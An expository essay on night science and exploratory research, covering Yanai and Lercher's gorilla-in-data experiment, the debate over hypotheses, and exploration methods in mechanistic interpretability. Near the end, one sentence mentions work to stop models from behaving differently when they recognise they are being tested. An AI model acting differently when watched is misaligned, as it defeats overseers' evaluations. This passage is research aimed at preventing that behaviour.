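# Night science and exploratory research in AI interpretability

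## What night science is, and what interpretability researchers study

Night science is the unstructured, associative part of research, in which scientists create questions and hypotheses. Day science is the structured part, in which they test a stated hypothesis against data. The French biologist François Jacob, who shared a 1965 Nobel Prize for discoveries about gene regulation in bacteria, drew the distinction in his autobiography, *The Statue Within*. The biologists Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher took it up in 2019 and have since produced a series of editorials, a podcast and a workshop about it.

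Interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour from what happens inside it. They can read every number in the network and still not know what to ask about it, so how to come up with hypotheses is a practical problem for them.

### Jacob's two kinds of science

Jacob was writing about the difference between how scientists do research and how they present it in print. *Night science* (2019), Yanai and Lercher's first editorial on the subject, quotes his description of night science as something that "hesitates, stumbles, recoils, sweats, wakes with a start". In a short essay, *From Night Bustle to Printed Quietness*, Jacob (2001) compared day science to a formal French garden and its reasoning to meshing gears. In night science, he wrote, hypotheses are vague premonitions and observations are unconnected. When scientists then write a paper, they replace the real order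 of events with the order that would have made sense if the conclusion had been clear from the start. Jacob compared the result to a history of a war based only on the general staff's press releases.

Jacob meant "night" partly literally. In *Night science*, a 2004 interview recorded for the archive Web of Stories, he described keeping pen and paper by the bed to write down ideas before morning. He thought most of them should be thrown away, but occasionally one or two were worth having.

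Yanai and Lercher treat day and night as frames of mind rather than times of day. More importantly, they disagree with Jacob about how night ideas reach the day. Jacob held that nobody can predict whether a night idea will get there, and that when one does, it arrives by chance. Yanai and Lercher believe the process has patterns that scientists can study and teach. They and their hosts have held more than 30 workshops and courses since 2021, according to the Night Science Institute's *The Night Science Workshop*. This is good evidence that scientists want such training, but it is harder to tell whether the training gives them better ideas, because the institute offers testimonials and no measurements.

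### A week in Heidelberg

The main example in the 2019 editorial is a project that came to nothing. About 15 years earlier, the two authors had set aside a week in Heidelberg to work on gene expression, the process by which a cell puts a gene to use. They had noticed that gene expression is very noisy and suspected that much of it might be random. Biologists already explained the evolution of genomes by natural selection together with random drift, and the two wondered whether the same forces explained patterns of gene expression.

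Without a hypothesis or a well-defined problem, they downloaded expression data from public databases and sat in a café from morning to night. Several times a day they agreed on an analysis, and each programmed it separately, one in Matlab and the other in R. Their first answers almost always differed, so each looked for errors in the code until the answers agreed. Then they had to interpret the result, which could usually mean several things. They kept reconsidering exactly what their question was and whether they had the right data to answer it.

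The double programming was a strict check within very loose work. It protected the researchers from mistaking a bug for a biological pattern, but it could not help them choose among interpretations of a number that both programs had computed correctly.

The week produced no publication and no hypothesis to test. Yanai and Lercher still count it as a success because both of them drew on its ideas in later proposals and papers, and they cite six papers from 2009 to 2016. They conclude that night science "never fails to be productive". The story doesn't support so broad a claim, because it is their own recollection and nobody can say which of the six papers they would have written without the week. It does show that working scientists can spend days on serious analysis without anything that a textbook would call a hypothesis.

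They based their "popping-out model" on such experience. They illustrate it with a landscape of isolated valleys, where a researcher begins in one valley with a current hypothesis. Day science allows small logical steps to neighbouring ideas, and established methods make each step safe, but no series of such steps leads into another valley. To reach one, the researcher has to "pop out" into a looser way of thinking, where an unexplained observation, an intuition or a principle from another field that only partly applies can suggest a distant idea. The researcher then returns to day science to see whether the idea has any apparent merit. If it does, a rigorous test may follow, but often it does not and the researcher pops out again. In a later editorial, *Improvisational science* (Yanai and Lercher, 2022), Lercher compares day science to gradient descent, a method that improves a solution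 by repeated small adjustments. It is quick, but it can settle on the best solution nearby and miss a better one elsewhere. The valleys are a metaphor, and Yanai and Lercher do not measure how far scientists' ideas move in either mode.

Several editorials describe what people do once they have popped out. *What is the question?* (2019) argues that a discovery often consists of finding a sharper question. Researchers who asked why bacteria have CRISPR elements, a repetitive structure in their DNA, had no place to look for an answer. Francisco Mojica asked instead why the stretches between the repeats resembled known DNA sequences. The answer was that they are copies of viral DNA, which guide a bacterial immune system. *Renaissance minds in 21st century science* (2020) discusses carrying ideas from one field to another, as Wilhelm Roux did in 1881 when he applied natural selection to competition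 among the cells of a body. The editorial admits that a scientist who ranges widely loses credibility among specialists, and that studies disagree on whether interdisciplinary papers have more impact.

*The two languages of science* (2020) distinguishes the language of night science, in which a biologist may ask what a protein "wants", from that of day science, in which the biologist asks whether the protein is necessary and sufficient for some effect. Yanai's group guessed that developing sperm cells switch on thousands of genes because they "want" more mutations. The data showed fewer mutations in those genes, so the group reversed its hypothesis. The loose phrase was useful because it led to a comparison that could contradict the guess. *Improvisational science* advises researchers to talk in pairs and to build on a partner's half-formed idea before criticising it, a habit borrowed from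 improvised theatre. Yanai and Lercher have also used an experiment with a gorilla hidden in a data set to argue that holding a hypothesis can make a researcher overlook things.

### Two older distinctions and an objection

Philosophers of science had long made a similar distinction between the context of discovery, in which someone conceives an idea, and the context of justification, in which people assess it. The terms are often associated with Hans Reichenbach. *Scientific Discovery*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes Karl Popper's view that how a new idea occurs to someone may interest psychologists but is irrelevant to the logic of knowledge. For much of the twentieth century, philosophers took this as a reason not to study discovery. Yanai and Lercher accept the distinction but want scientists to study how ideas arise.

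An earlier account, by William Whewell in 1840, includes a stage between the "happy thought" and its verification that a simple division into two leaves out. In this stage, the scientist goes back and forth between clarifying the idea and making the relevant facts more exact. Much of what happened in the Heidelberg café fits this stage better than it fits either dreaming or testing.

The statistician John Tukey drew a similar distinction between exploratory data analysis, in which an analyst looks through data for whatever may be there, and confirmatory analysis, which tests a question fixed in advance. In *We Need Both Exploratory and Confirmatory*, Tukey (1980) argued that the two complement each other. According to the abstract, which the statistics-teaching site CAUSEweb reprints, ideas come from previous exploration more often than from "lightning strokes". Jacob, who wrote of ideas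 arriving like thunder, would probably have disagreed. Tukey's exploration is also narrower than night science because it requires data to look at, while a night science idea may come from a conversation or a dream.

A scientist who accepts all this can still object that the division is artificial. The systems that biologists study are connected in ways that no single experiment isolates. To test a narrow hypothesis well, a researcher therefore has to speculate about which hidden correlations might have produced the same result. Giving this speculation a separate name may only encourage people to treat it as a hobby. Gelman (2025) makes a parallel case about statistics in *"Exploratory data analysis" and "confirmatory data analysis" are the same thing*. A graph and a significance test both compare data with what an analyst would expect under some model, and data can look surprising only relative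 to an expectation.

The 2019 editorial already accepts much of this objection. It describes changing modes several times a day, and the popping-out model consists almost entirely of such changes. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) likewise applies the two labels to research aims rather than whole studies, because one study can have both. The objection therefore succeeds against treating night and day as separate jobs or separate phases of a project. But a hypothesis that a researcher held before seeing the data still differs from one that the same data suggested, because a pattern will always agree with the idea it gave rise to, whether the analyst shows it as a graph or as a test result.

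### Inside a neural network

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output through many layers of simple units. For a given input, each unit produces a number called its activation. Engineers choose the layout and the training procedure, which then automatically adjusts the network's internal settings. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Most of the work described here belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand.

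Researchers usually begin by looking for features, which are properties of the input that the network appears to represent. Early studies examined one unit at a time. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected units by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Other units respond to several unrelated properties. One hypothesis, called superposition and summarised in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), is that networks represent more features than they have units by storing them as overlapping combinations of activations. On that view, a feature is often a direction, meaning a fixed proportion among the activations of several units.

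As an example, suppose a layer has only two units but has to represent three properties of a passage: being in French, being in quotation marks, and being about money. The last three columns of the table belong to a sparse autoencoder, which is explained below.

| Passage | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| In quotation marks | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
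| About money | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French, in quotation marks | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Unit 2 gives 0.5 for both the French passage and the quotation, so its value alone doesn't distinguish them. The two units together do, because each property has its own direction.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property from a network's activations. Given passages labelled "French" or "not French", a probe could learn to multiply unit 1 by 0.87 and unit 2 by 0.5, add the two, and classify a passage as French whenever the sum is above 0.25. The sum is about 1 for the first passage, about −0.5 for the second and third, and 0.5 for the last, so the probe classifies all four correctly. Researchers can train this probe only if someone has already thought of French and labelled the examples.

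A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train, without labels, to rewrite activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary of candidate features. In the example, three items are enough. The autoencoder compares the activations with each item's direction, multiplying and adding as the probe does, and sets any negative result to zero, which gives the strength of each item. For the French quotation, it picks the right two items but at half their proper strength, which shows why the method suits features that rarely occur together. The items have no names, so a researcher has to look at the passages that make item A strong and guess that it stands for French, and that guess is a hypothesis like any other. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders on models with billions of internal settings.

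Neither tool can establish on its own what the network is doing. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a successful probe shows that information is available in the activations, but not whether the network uses it. They add that a sparse autoencoder's features are not the only way to divide up the activations. The activations in the table, for example, can also be correctly described by how active unit 1 and unit 2 are.

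### A field without settled units

The word "feature" has no agreed meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers use it for, among other things, individual units, directions and the components of circuits (groups of parts that carry out a computation together), and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes features as parts of the model, such as units, from features as properties of the input, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge, two senses that researchers often conflate.

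The untidy vocabulary matters because day science needs a hypothesis whose terms are fixed. Suppose two researchers ask whether the invented layer represents French. One looks for a unit that responds only to French and finds none, while the other looks for a direction and finds it at once. Neither has made a mistake, because they chose different kinds of object before testing anything. Hu and colleagues recommend treating that choice as a hypothesis in its own right. They describe a similar history in neuroscience, where early researchers asked which single cell responds to a face, later ones asked what many cells convey jointly, and others asked how the joint pattern changes over time. Each step was more like Mojica's change of question about CRISPR than like a test.

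In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note that researchers do not understand a network as a whole, even though they know every part of it exactly. They argue that features are unseen entities that scientists must posit and then discover, as physicists did with subatomic particles. They also recommend approaching networks as naturalists, an attitude close to the one Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn defend in an essay on exploratory work.

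The same access makes it unusually easy to return to day science. A researcher can repeat an observation exactly, or change any activation and watch what happens to the output, whereas a biologist might need a new round of laboratory work. That ought to favour frequent small tests of night-science ideas. Yet the field is short of claims that others can falsify and reproduce, as well as ideas, and Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability researchers to make such claims.

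## Does having a hypothesis make researchers miss things?

Yanai and Lercher claim that having a hypothesis makes researchers overlook things, and other people can test this claim. They supported it with an experiment on students in their 2020 editorial, *A hypothesis is a liability*. The editorial was one of the 100 most discussed academic articles of 2020, according to a 2021 post of the same name on the Night Science project's website. It also started an argument with five other scientists about whether anyone can look at data without a hypothesis.

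### A gorilla in the data

The experiment copies a famous one by the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris. In the original, people watch a video of two teams passing basketballs and count the passes made by the team in white. Halfway through, a person in a gorilla suit walks into view, beats their chest and leaves. About half of the people counting miss the gorilla, while hardly anyone misses it when simply watching.

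For their version, Yanai and Lercher invented data on 1,786 people. Two files, one for men and one for women, listed each person's body mass index (BMI) and step count for one day. A plot of steps against BMI shows a gorilla waving, but a student who only calculates averages and correlations will not find it.

One group of students had to test three hypotheses: that men and women differ in average step count, that steps and BMI are negatively correlated in women, and that they are positively correlated in men. These students also had to say what else they could conclude. The other group got only an open question about what the data showed.

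| Group | Found the gorilla | Missed it | Share who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | 9 | 5 | 64% |
| Three hypotheses | 5 | 14 | 26% |

Yanai and Lercher write that students without a hypothesis were almost five times more likely to discover the gorilla (odds ratio 4.8, P = 0.034, N = 33). This overstates the result because an odds ratio compares odds, not probabilities. The odds of finding the gorilla were 9 to 5 for students without a hypothesis and 5 to 14 for students with one, so those without one were about two and a half times as likely to find it.

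Yanai and Lercher then explored their results and noticed, without having set out to test it, that students with hypotheses were more likely to skip the exercise or give up after the first steps (odds ratio 2.15, P = 0.21, N = 44). They acknowledge that this difference is not statistically significant and offer it as an idea for further experiments.

### How strong the evidence is

With 33 students, the main result depends heavily on each of them. The P value comes from Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. The counts give 0.034 only if the test is one-sided, meaning that it counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test gives 0.040. If one fewer student in the open-question group had found the gorilla, the one-sided value would have been 0.076, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

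In *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, published on Bayesian Spectacles, the statisticians Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau reanalysed the counts. They calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The data were 5.88 times more likely if hypotheses make students miss the gorilla than if they have no effect. Someone who began with even odds should end up about 86% confident in the effect. When Wagenmakers and Gronau also allowed for an effect in the opposite direction, the factor fell to 3.0. They find the claim plausible but think the effect could be anywhere from huge to tiny. They hoped for a larger experiment, but nobody seems to have published one.

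According to the full instructions in the blog post *Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025), the groups differed in more than their hypotheses, so a larger sample would not fix the design. The open question began "Examine the data appropriately! What do you notice?" The other students got no such encouragement and had to work through three statistical tests before they could look for anything else. They may have missed the gorilla because they were busy or because nobody had asked them to look. A better comparison would encourage both groups equally and give the control group a hypothesis-free task of the same length. Both groups also had to assume that BMI and steps were normally distributed, which removed a common reason to plot data before testing it.

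Researchers can have a hypothesis and still plot the data. Yamamoto and Yasumizu (2020) work through the same three hypotheses in *仮説に基づいたデータ解析における先入観の弊害*, a tutorial for the Python club at Osaka University's medical school. They plot the raw points before calculating any correlation, because a correlation can mislead when the relationship is curved or there are outliers. The gorilla is obvious in the plot. They knew about it in advance, so the tutorial demonstrates the approach but doesn't test it. Still, it suggests that many of the students lacked the habit of plotting.

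Boger, Most and Franconeri (2021) also found evidence that a narrow task can make people miss a pattern in a plot they are looking at. In *Jurassic Mark*, they asked participants to judge one set of points in a scatterplot while the other points formed a dinosaur. With one second to look, 93% missed the dinosaur, compared with 25% when they had no incentive to ignore those points. With two and a half seconds, the figures were 61% and 11%. This supports the psychological half of Yanai and Lercher's claim better than their own experiment does. But participants missed the dinosaur less often with even a little more time, and researchers usually have hours to study a plot.

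### The missing students

Yanai and Lercher do not explain in the editorial why one analysis has 33 students and the other 44. Leaving out 11 students who gave up would not account for the difference, because no way of dividing them between the two groups produces the reported odds ratio of 2.15. The closest is eight from the group with hypotheses and three from the other, which gives about 2.0. The two analyses must have counted students in some other way. *Your AI can't see gorillas* gives different totals, with 119 students receiving the hypotheses and 45 the open question, although Yanai and Lercher have described the groups as halves.

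Uneven dropout could change the result a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that eight students with hypotheses and three without gave up. If none of the 11 would have found the gorilla, the success rates become 19% with a hypothesis and 53% without, and the gap remains. If all eight would have found it and none of the three, the rates become 48% and 53%, and the gap almost disappears. The second case is unlikely if the students who quit were the least interested, but more plausible if some of them plotted the data, saw a cartoon gorilla and decided that the exercise was a joke.

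### Giving the data to language models

In the blog post *Your AI can't see gorillas*, a bioinformatician gave ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same data and the open question. Both drew a scatterplot, then reported averages and other routine statistics without mentioning anything odd. After the blogger uploaded an image of the plot and asked again, ChatGPT mentioned an "artistic pattern", and Claude inferred from the curves and gaps that the data were artificial. Neither recognised a gorilla. The models had no hypothesis to distract them, so their failure was different from the students'. They made the plot but apparently did not look at it. The blogger did not try giving the models the three hypotheses, so we can't tell from this test whether they would have done worse with them.

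Posit, a company that makes data-analysis software, has tested the effect of expectations more directly. In one example from its *AI and machine learning*, the testers secretly altered a well-known data set so that larger diamonds cost less. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro plotted the altered data but still described price as rising with size.

Newer models rarely make this mistake. In July 2026, Posit (2026) introduced a harder test with subtle flaws like those in real data, such as a few values filled in along a straight line. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 16%. The models reliably mentioned slightly more obvious flaws, so Posit thinks they mostly could not see the subtle ones. The models also sometimes added a fitted line to a plot without being asked, and were then much less likely to notice the flaw. A fitted line is a kind of hypothesis drawn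 over the data, so this result is consistent with Yanai and Lercher's claim. But the models chose when to add a line, and those plots may have differed in other ways.

### The argument with Felin and colleagues

Yanai and Lercher had defended "fishing expeditions". Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) reply in *The data-hypothesis relationship* that fishing requires a net and that each net catches only certain fish. They agree that a bad hypothesis is a liability but deny that anyone can explore data without any hypothesis. In their view, researchers need some expectation about what matters, which they call a "proto-hypothesis" even if it is only a hunch, to choose what to measure, which software to use or which correlation to follow up.

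Felin and colleagues also object to the use of a gorilla, because a gorilla in health data is irrelevant to health, just as a cloud shaped like a gorilla is of no interest to a meteorologist. Everyone recognises a gorilla at once, whereas a scientific discovery usually makes sense only to someone with the right question. They compare the experiment to a magician's misdirection, because the experimenters hide an object, distract people and then reveal what they missed. In an earlier study of this type, 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules missed a gorilla in the scans that was 48 times the size of a nodule. Felin and colleagues presume that the radiologists would have found it if someone had asked them to look for something unusual.

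Their larger claim is that hypotheses come before data. Physicists predicted gravitational waves long before anyone could detect them. They built extremely sensitive instruments because of that prediction, and without it there would have been no data to explore.

Yanai and Lercher answered their critics in *The data-hypothesis conversation* (2021). They define a hypothesis as an idea that a researcher sets out to test, and accuse the critics of stretching the word to cover every mental construct. They had already written in the original editorial that an explorer needs a detailed background of expectations. They say the gorilla experiment was meant to test whether hypotheses distract people. Spotting the gorilla showed only whether students had plotted the data, and the shapes of data clouds do matter to scientists because they reveal clusters and outliers.

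Yanai took part in a cancer project that collected data to see whether tumours progress through a series of known cell states. The team found little sign of that but noticed an unusual, poorly understood state, so it gathered new data to check whether the state was real. The team collected each data set to test a hypothesis, and each new hypothesis came from an earlier data set.

Yanai and Lercher also used an example from the career of one of the critics, the physiologist Denis Noble. In 1979 his colleagues found an electrical current in the heart that behaved so strangely that they called it the "funny" current. Yanai and Lercher write that nobody had predicted its strangeness. Noble and his co-authors disagree in a rejoinder, *Data bias* (2021). The team was working with a 1975 model of heart rhythm. The current switched on and off almost exactly as the model predicted, but it did not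 reverse direction when the voltage across the cell membrane became more negative. Many currents in the body behave the same way, so this one seemed strange only in comparison with the model.

Much of this dispute is about the word "hypothesis". Both sides accept that researchers need expectations to notice anything surprising. Felin and colleagues call those expectations hypotheses, while Yanai and Lercher call them background. *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* (2024) adds that a better model of what to expect makes a graph more informative, which both sides could accept.

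The critics concede more on the empirical question than they seem to notice. If people would find the gorilla when asked to look for something unusual, but miss it when asked to look for nodules, then the assigned question narrows what they see, as Yanai and Lercher claimed. But the funny current counts against their editorial's title, because a precise prediction made the oddity visible. A hypothesis can draw a researcher's attention away from unrelated things and still make the researcher more sensitive to results that contradict it.

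Felin and colleagues think the remedy for a blinding hypothesis is a better hypothesis, while Yanai and Lercher recommend spending some time with the data without any particular hypothesis. Neither side has compared the two remedies. In *Exploring the Gap between Informal Mental and Formal Statistical Models*, Pfister, Wattenberg and colleagues (2021) think people probably do bring a mental model to a data set, and suggest that some ways of using it may be better than others.

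### When people expect a particular answer

Later in 2021, Yanai and Lercher reported a larger experiment on how expectations affect the reading of a plot, in *Novel predictions arise from contradictions*. They asked 171 computer science students whether they expected wealth and happiness to be positively or negatively correlated, then showed them a plot of invented data with a different colour for each of four age groups. Across all the points, richer people were less happy, but within each age group richer people were happier. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which accounting for another variable reverses a correlation.

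The students had to say whether the data suggested that wealth leads to happiness. Of the 119 who had expected a positive correlation, 42 (35%) said yes, compared with 7 of the 52 (13%) who had expected a negative one. The odds ratio was 3.48, with a one-sided P of 0.0024.

This is stronger statistical evidence than the gorilla experiment provides, but for a different claim. All of the students had stated an expectation, so there was no open-minded group to compare them with. Yanai and Lercher did not assign the expectations at random, and some students may have answered from what they believed about money without studying the plot. Most of those who expected a positive correlation still did not report one. Yanai and Lercher consider "yes" the better answer, because age explains the overall negative trend. The students who expected a positive correlation were therefore more likely to find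 the less obvious pattern, so their bias helped in this case.

The editorial recommends testing several competing hypotheses, or imagining the paper a rival laboratory would write to attack the project. Both methods add hypotheses, which is close to what Felin and colleagues had advised.

### The cost of exploring freely

Yanai and Lercher accept that night science has its own weakness, apophenia, which means seeing connections between unrelated things. People are good at finding patterns, which gives them new ideas as well as false ones. The 2020 editorial encourages researchers to compare everything with everything else, and the more comparisons they make, the more will look striking by chance.

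The gorilla experiment measured only whether students found a pattern that was really there, not how many false patterns each group reported. Students with the open question might have reported more false patterns, and a fuller experiment would test this by giving some students data with no hidden pattern. The successes in the editorial show that exploration can lead to discoveries. Lercher's group, for example, was looking for support for a hypothesis about how *E. coli* evolves when it found that none of more than 3,000 metabolic innovations had required more than one transfer of DNA from another organism. But the editorial gives no count of the explorations that led nowhere.

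They rely on day science to expose the false patterns. This works only if somebody tests each idea on data other than the data that suggested it. Their own observation that students with hypotheses gave up more often is an example of an idea that needs such a test. They found it by looking through finished results, and it would make a memorable claim about teaching, but with a P value of 0.21 it could easily be due to chance.

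## How to explore a model before there is a hypothesis

Interpretability researchers have written a good deal of advice about exploring models, but none of it seems to draw on or cite Yanai and Lercher's work on night science. The AI paper *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) does cite them, but it is about making language models better at producing research ideas, not explaining how the models work. People in the two fields seem to have arrived at similar habits independently, which is mildly encouraging but doesn't show that the habits work.

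### Why measurement can come too early

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn (2024), interpretability researchers at the AI company Anthropic, argue that their field is too young to rely mainly on measurements. Physicists can use gravitational waves to test general relativity against a rival theory because they know the serious candidates and can calculate a number on which the two differ. A physicist in the 1800s trying to explain the Sun's heat could have tested every available theory and still missed the answer, because nobody had thought of nuclear physics. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability researchers are in a similar position to that 1800s physicist. A single number can help them choose between two hypotheses, but it contains too little information to suggest a new one.

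A summary statistic can also hide what a plot would show at once. The best-known example is Anscombe's quartet, four sets of 11 points with almost the same means, standard deviations and correlations. When plotted, one is a loose cloud around a line, one is a smooth curve, one is a straight line with a stray point, and one is a vertical stack with a single point far to the side. Summary statistics similarly hid the gorilla in Yanai and Lercher's dataset from the students who missed it.

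Olah and Jermyn think summary statistics are popular partly because they fit standard graphs, whereas richer data often need a custom visualisation. A standard graph also looks scientific even when nobody knows what the number on it means. They criticise papers that define a metric, assert that it corresponds to some interesting property, and then measure it with great care. The error bars in such a paper show only how precisely the researchers measured the metric, so they are no evidence that it tracks the property.

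Jermyn and three colleagues had been misled by numbers themselves, as they report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder with a penalty proportional to the strength of each item it uses, so that it learns to use few items. The penalty has a side effect. An item at strength 10 costs ten times as much as one at strength 1, so the autoencoder also learns to make its strong items weaker than they should be. The team tried a different penalty:

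(A/B) × tanh(Bx)

Here x is the strength of an item, A and B are constants the researchers choose, and the function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. If A and B are both 1, a strength of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 0.1, as it would under the usual penalty. Strengths of 5 and 10 both give a penalty of about 1, so shrinking a strong item barely reduces the penalty.

The team used two standard measures: how many features the autoencoder used at a time, and how well the original model still performed when the autoencoder's output replaced the real activations. For a given number of features, the new penalty preserved more of the model's performance, often by a wide margin. But when the researchers looked at the features, they found them much harder to interpret. Many were active very often, the worst of them more than 10% of the time. Changing A, B and the autoencoder's design did not help,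 so the team put the idea aside.

The report is brief and gives no figures for how much harder the features were to interpret. Anthropic asks readers to treat such updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Still, the case shows how two reasonable measures can improve while interpretability gets worse. Another update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the site where Anthropic's team publishes this work, warns that an autoencoder's training score is an imperfect guide to how useful its features are and may be a worse one in larger autoencoders.

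### The signal of structure

People who inspect features by eye can fool themselves too, as Olah and Jermyn admit. They suspect that one of the most reliable safeguards is what they call the signal of structure, a pattern too complex to be noise or a product of the measurement. Such a pattern must reflect something in the object, even if nobody yet understands what. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope in the 17th century, he needed no significance test, because no flaw in a lens could produce such detailed and regular compartments. The cells would have been just as real if he had first looked at hundreds of dull objects and not mentioned them. But a researcher who uses an ordinary statistical test and hides hundreds of failed attempts can present a chance result as a discovery.

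Their main example from a neural network is the curve detectors in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Each detector is a unit that responds to curves at a particular angle. The network's weights, which determine how strongly one unit affects another, form an orderly pattern between the detectors in successive layers. Detectors tend to excite later detectors for similar angles and suppress those for opposite angles. This pattern is far too intricate to have arisen by chance, though researchers can argue about what it means.

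A striking pattern is good evidence about a network only if it could not have come from somewhere else. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's output, often look detailed, but much of that detail comes from the original image. Patterns in the weights between curve detectors are more convincing because no image is involved. Someone who sees a pattern in a language model's activations should ask whether the text alone could have produced it.

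Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for the signal of structure, and an observer who underestimates how much structure noise or the method can produce will see it too often. Researchers have found features that look meaningful even in untrained networks. Looking for this signal works best for patterns like Hooke's cells, and much less well for a list of 20 passages that seem to have something in common.

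### From a vague question to a testable one

Olah and Jermyn explain why researchers should explore but say less about what to do on a particular afternoon. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has supervised more than 20 papers and gives more practical advice. Nanda (2025), in *How I Think About My Research Process*, divides a project into four stages:

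1. Choose a problem. Beginners can take one from a mentor or extend an existing paper.
2. Explore, with no aim except to gain information.
3. Test specific hypotheses, while looking for bugs, other explanations and simpler methods that do just as well.
4. Write up the findings as a few claims, with enough evidence to persuade a sceptic. Writing often reveals a missing experiment, which may send the researcher back to an earlier stage.

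Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they are in the second stage but believe they are in the third, so they feel they ought to have a hypothesis and an obvious next step. He tells them to run many quick experiments, plot the results in different ways, and keep a document of the most striking ones to make connections easier to spot. He suggests making a new plot every few minutes if the experiments are fast enough, and repeatedly asking "am I getting enough information per unit time?" This favours rough experiments over slow, conclusive ones, because an explorer does not yet know which question a conclusive experiment should answer.

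His example starts with the question "what changes in an LLM during chat fine-tuning?" Chat fine-tuning is the extra training that turns a model that only continues text into one that answers users. A researcher can't tell from this question where to look or what would count as an answer. By exploring, they may realize that it matters where the model stores information about a request. They can then ask the much narrower question of whether chat models store a summary of the user's prompt at the special marker that ends the user's turn.

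Nanda offers this as an illustration and does not report an answer, but a researcher could test it by training a probe on the activations at the marker to detect the prompt's topic. If the probe succeeds, the researcher could check whether the model uses the information by replacing those activations with ones from a prompt on another topic and seeing whether the answer changes. Either experiment could fail, whereas no experiment could have refuted the original question.

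### Twenty hours with Othello

Nanda followed a similar path in a weekend project published in 2023 as *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, along with a log of how he did it. Othello-GPT is a small language model that researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. Earlier researchers had read the positions of the pieces from its activations with a complicated probe, but linear probes, like the one for French passages, had done badly.

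Nanda began by playing Othello, a game he did not know, and writing tools to draw the board. With no clear next step, he plotted how much each layer contributed to the model's predictions, then looked at how the model drew on earlier moves, and got stuck. Next he tried activation patching, which involves running a model on two nearly identical inputs and copying activations from one run into the other to see which of them account for the difference in output. He took the first 30 moves of a game and changed only the 30th, so that a square he labelled C0 went from legal to illegal. Copying one unit's activation from the original run undid 75% of the effect on the prediction for C0.

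He then looked at the positions, among about 3,000 moves, in which this unit was most active. The pattern became clear when he labeled the pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The unit was active when the opponent had a piece on D1 and the player had one on E2. These squares lie on a diagonal from C0. The unit was detecting one of the ways C0 could be a legal move in Othello, because a piece there would trap the opponent's piece between two of the player's own.

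This suggested that linear probes had failed because researchers trained them to detect black and white, while the network tracked "mine" and "theirs", which change colour every turn. Like Mojica with CRISPR, Nanda made progress by changing the question. He trained separate linear probes for the two players' moves, and they worked.

The project is an unusually favourable case because the state of an Othello board is known, so Nanda could check a probe's answers exactly. This is rarely possible for features of an ordinary language model. He thinks he was lucky and warns against generalising from one example. The probes also did not show how the model works out the state of the board. In 2024, researchers in his training programme found evidence that it uses many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board.

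### When to stop exploring

Nanda considers a researcher ready to move from exploring to testing once they can write down a hypothesis and say what evidence would show it to be true or false. It is too early if some results remain unexplained or if the researcher has not looked for other explanations, because the right explanation is usually one that nobody has thought of yet. Nanda advises trying another approach after two hours of learning nothing, and says it is fine to choose another problem after two or three dead ends. Strange results during testing are a reason to go back to exploring.

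A single prompt that looks interesting is enough evidence during exploration, but Nanda recommends choosing examples at random to test a hypothesis, because it is easy to pick favourable ones without noticing.

He had been less patient with Othello. His instinct was to examine many more units before training a probe, but he trained it at once because the idea would be important if true. This was a reasonable exception, because running a quick test that can refute an idea may take less work than looking for more reasons to believe it.

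### How much freedom explorers should have

By December 2025, Nanda's team wanted stricter limits on exploration. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a given number of features. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he did not learn much in the first half of 2024. The team learned more once it tried to put the autoencoders to use. They were good at revealing things researchers had not expected, but simpler methods usually did better when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

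The team now recommends proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that researchers use to check their progress towards a larger goal. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they recognise a test, a suitable proxy task is to stop a current model from doing so. In an exploratory project, researchers need not choose the task in advance. They start with a type of model or behaviour that is likely to matter later and explore freely for a fixed period (the team aims for two weeks). Every few days, they ask whether they have found anything interesting. At the end, they look for a proxy task that confirms what they have found, which can be as simple as predicting the effect of a change to the model. If they cannot find one, they should move on after at most one extension.

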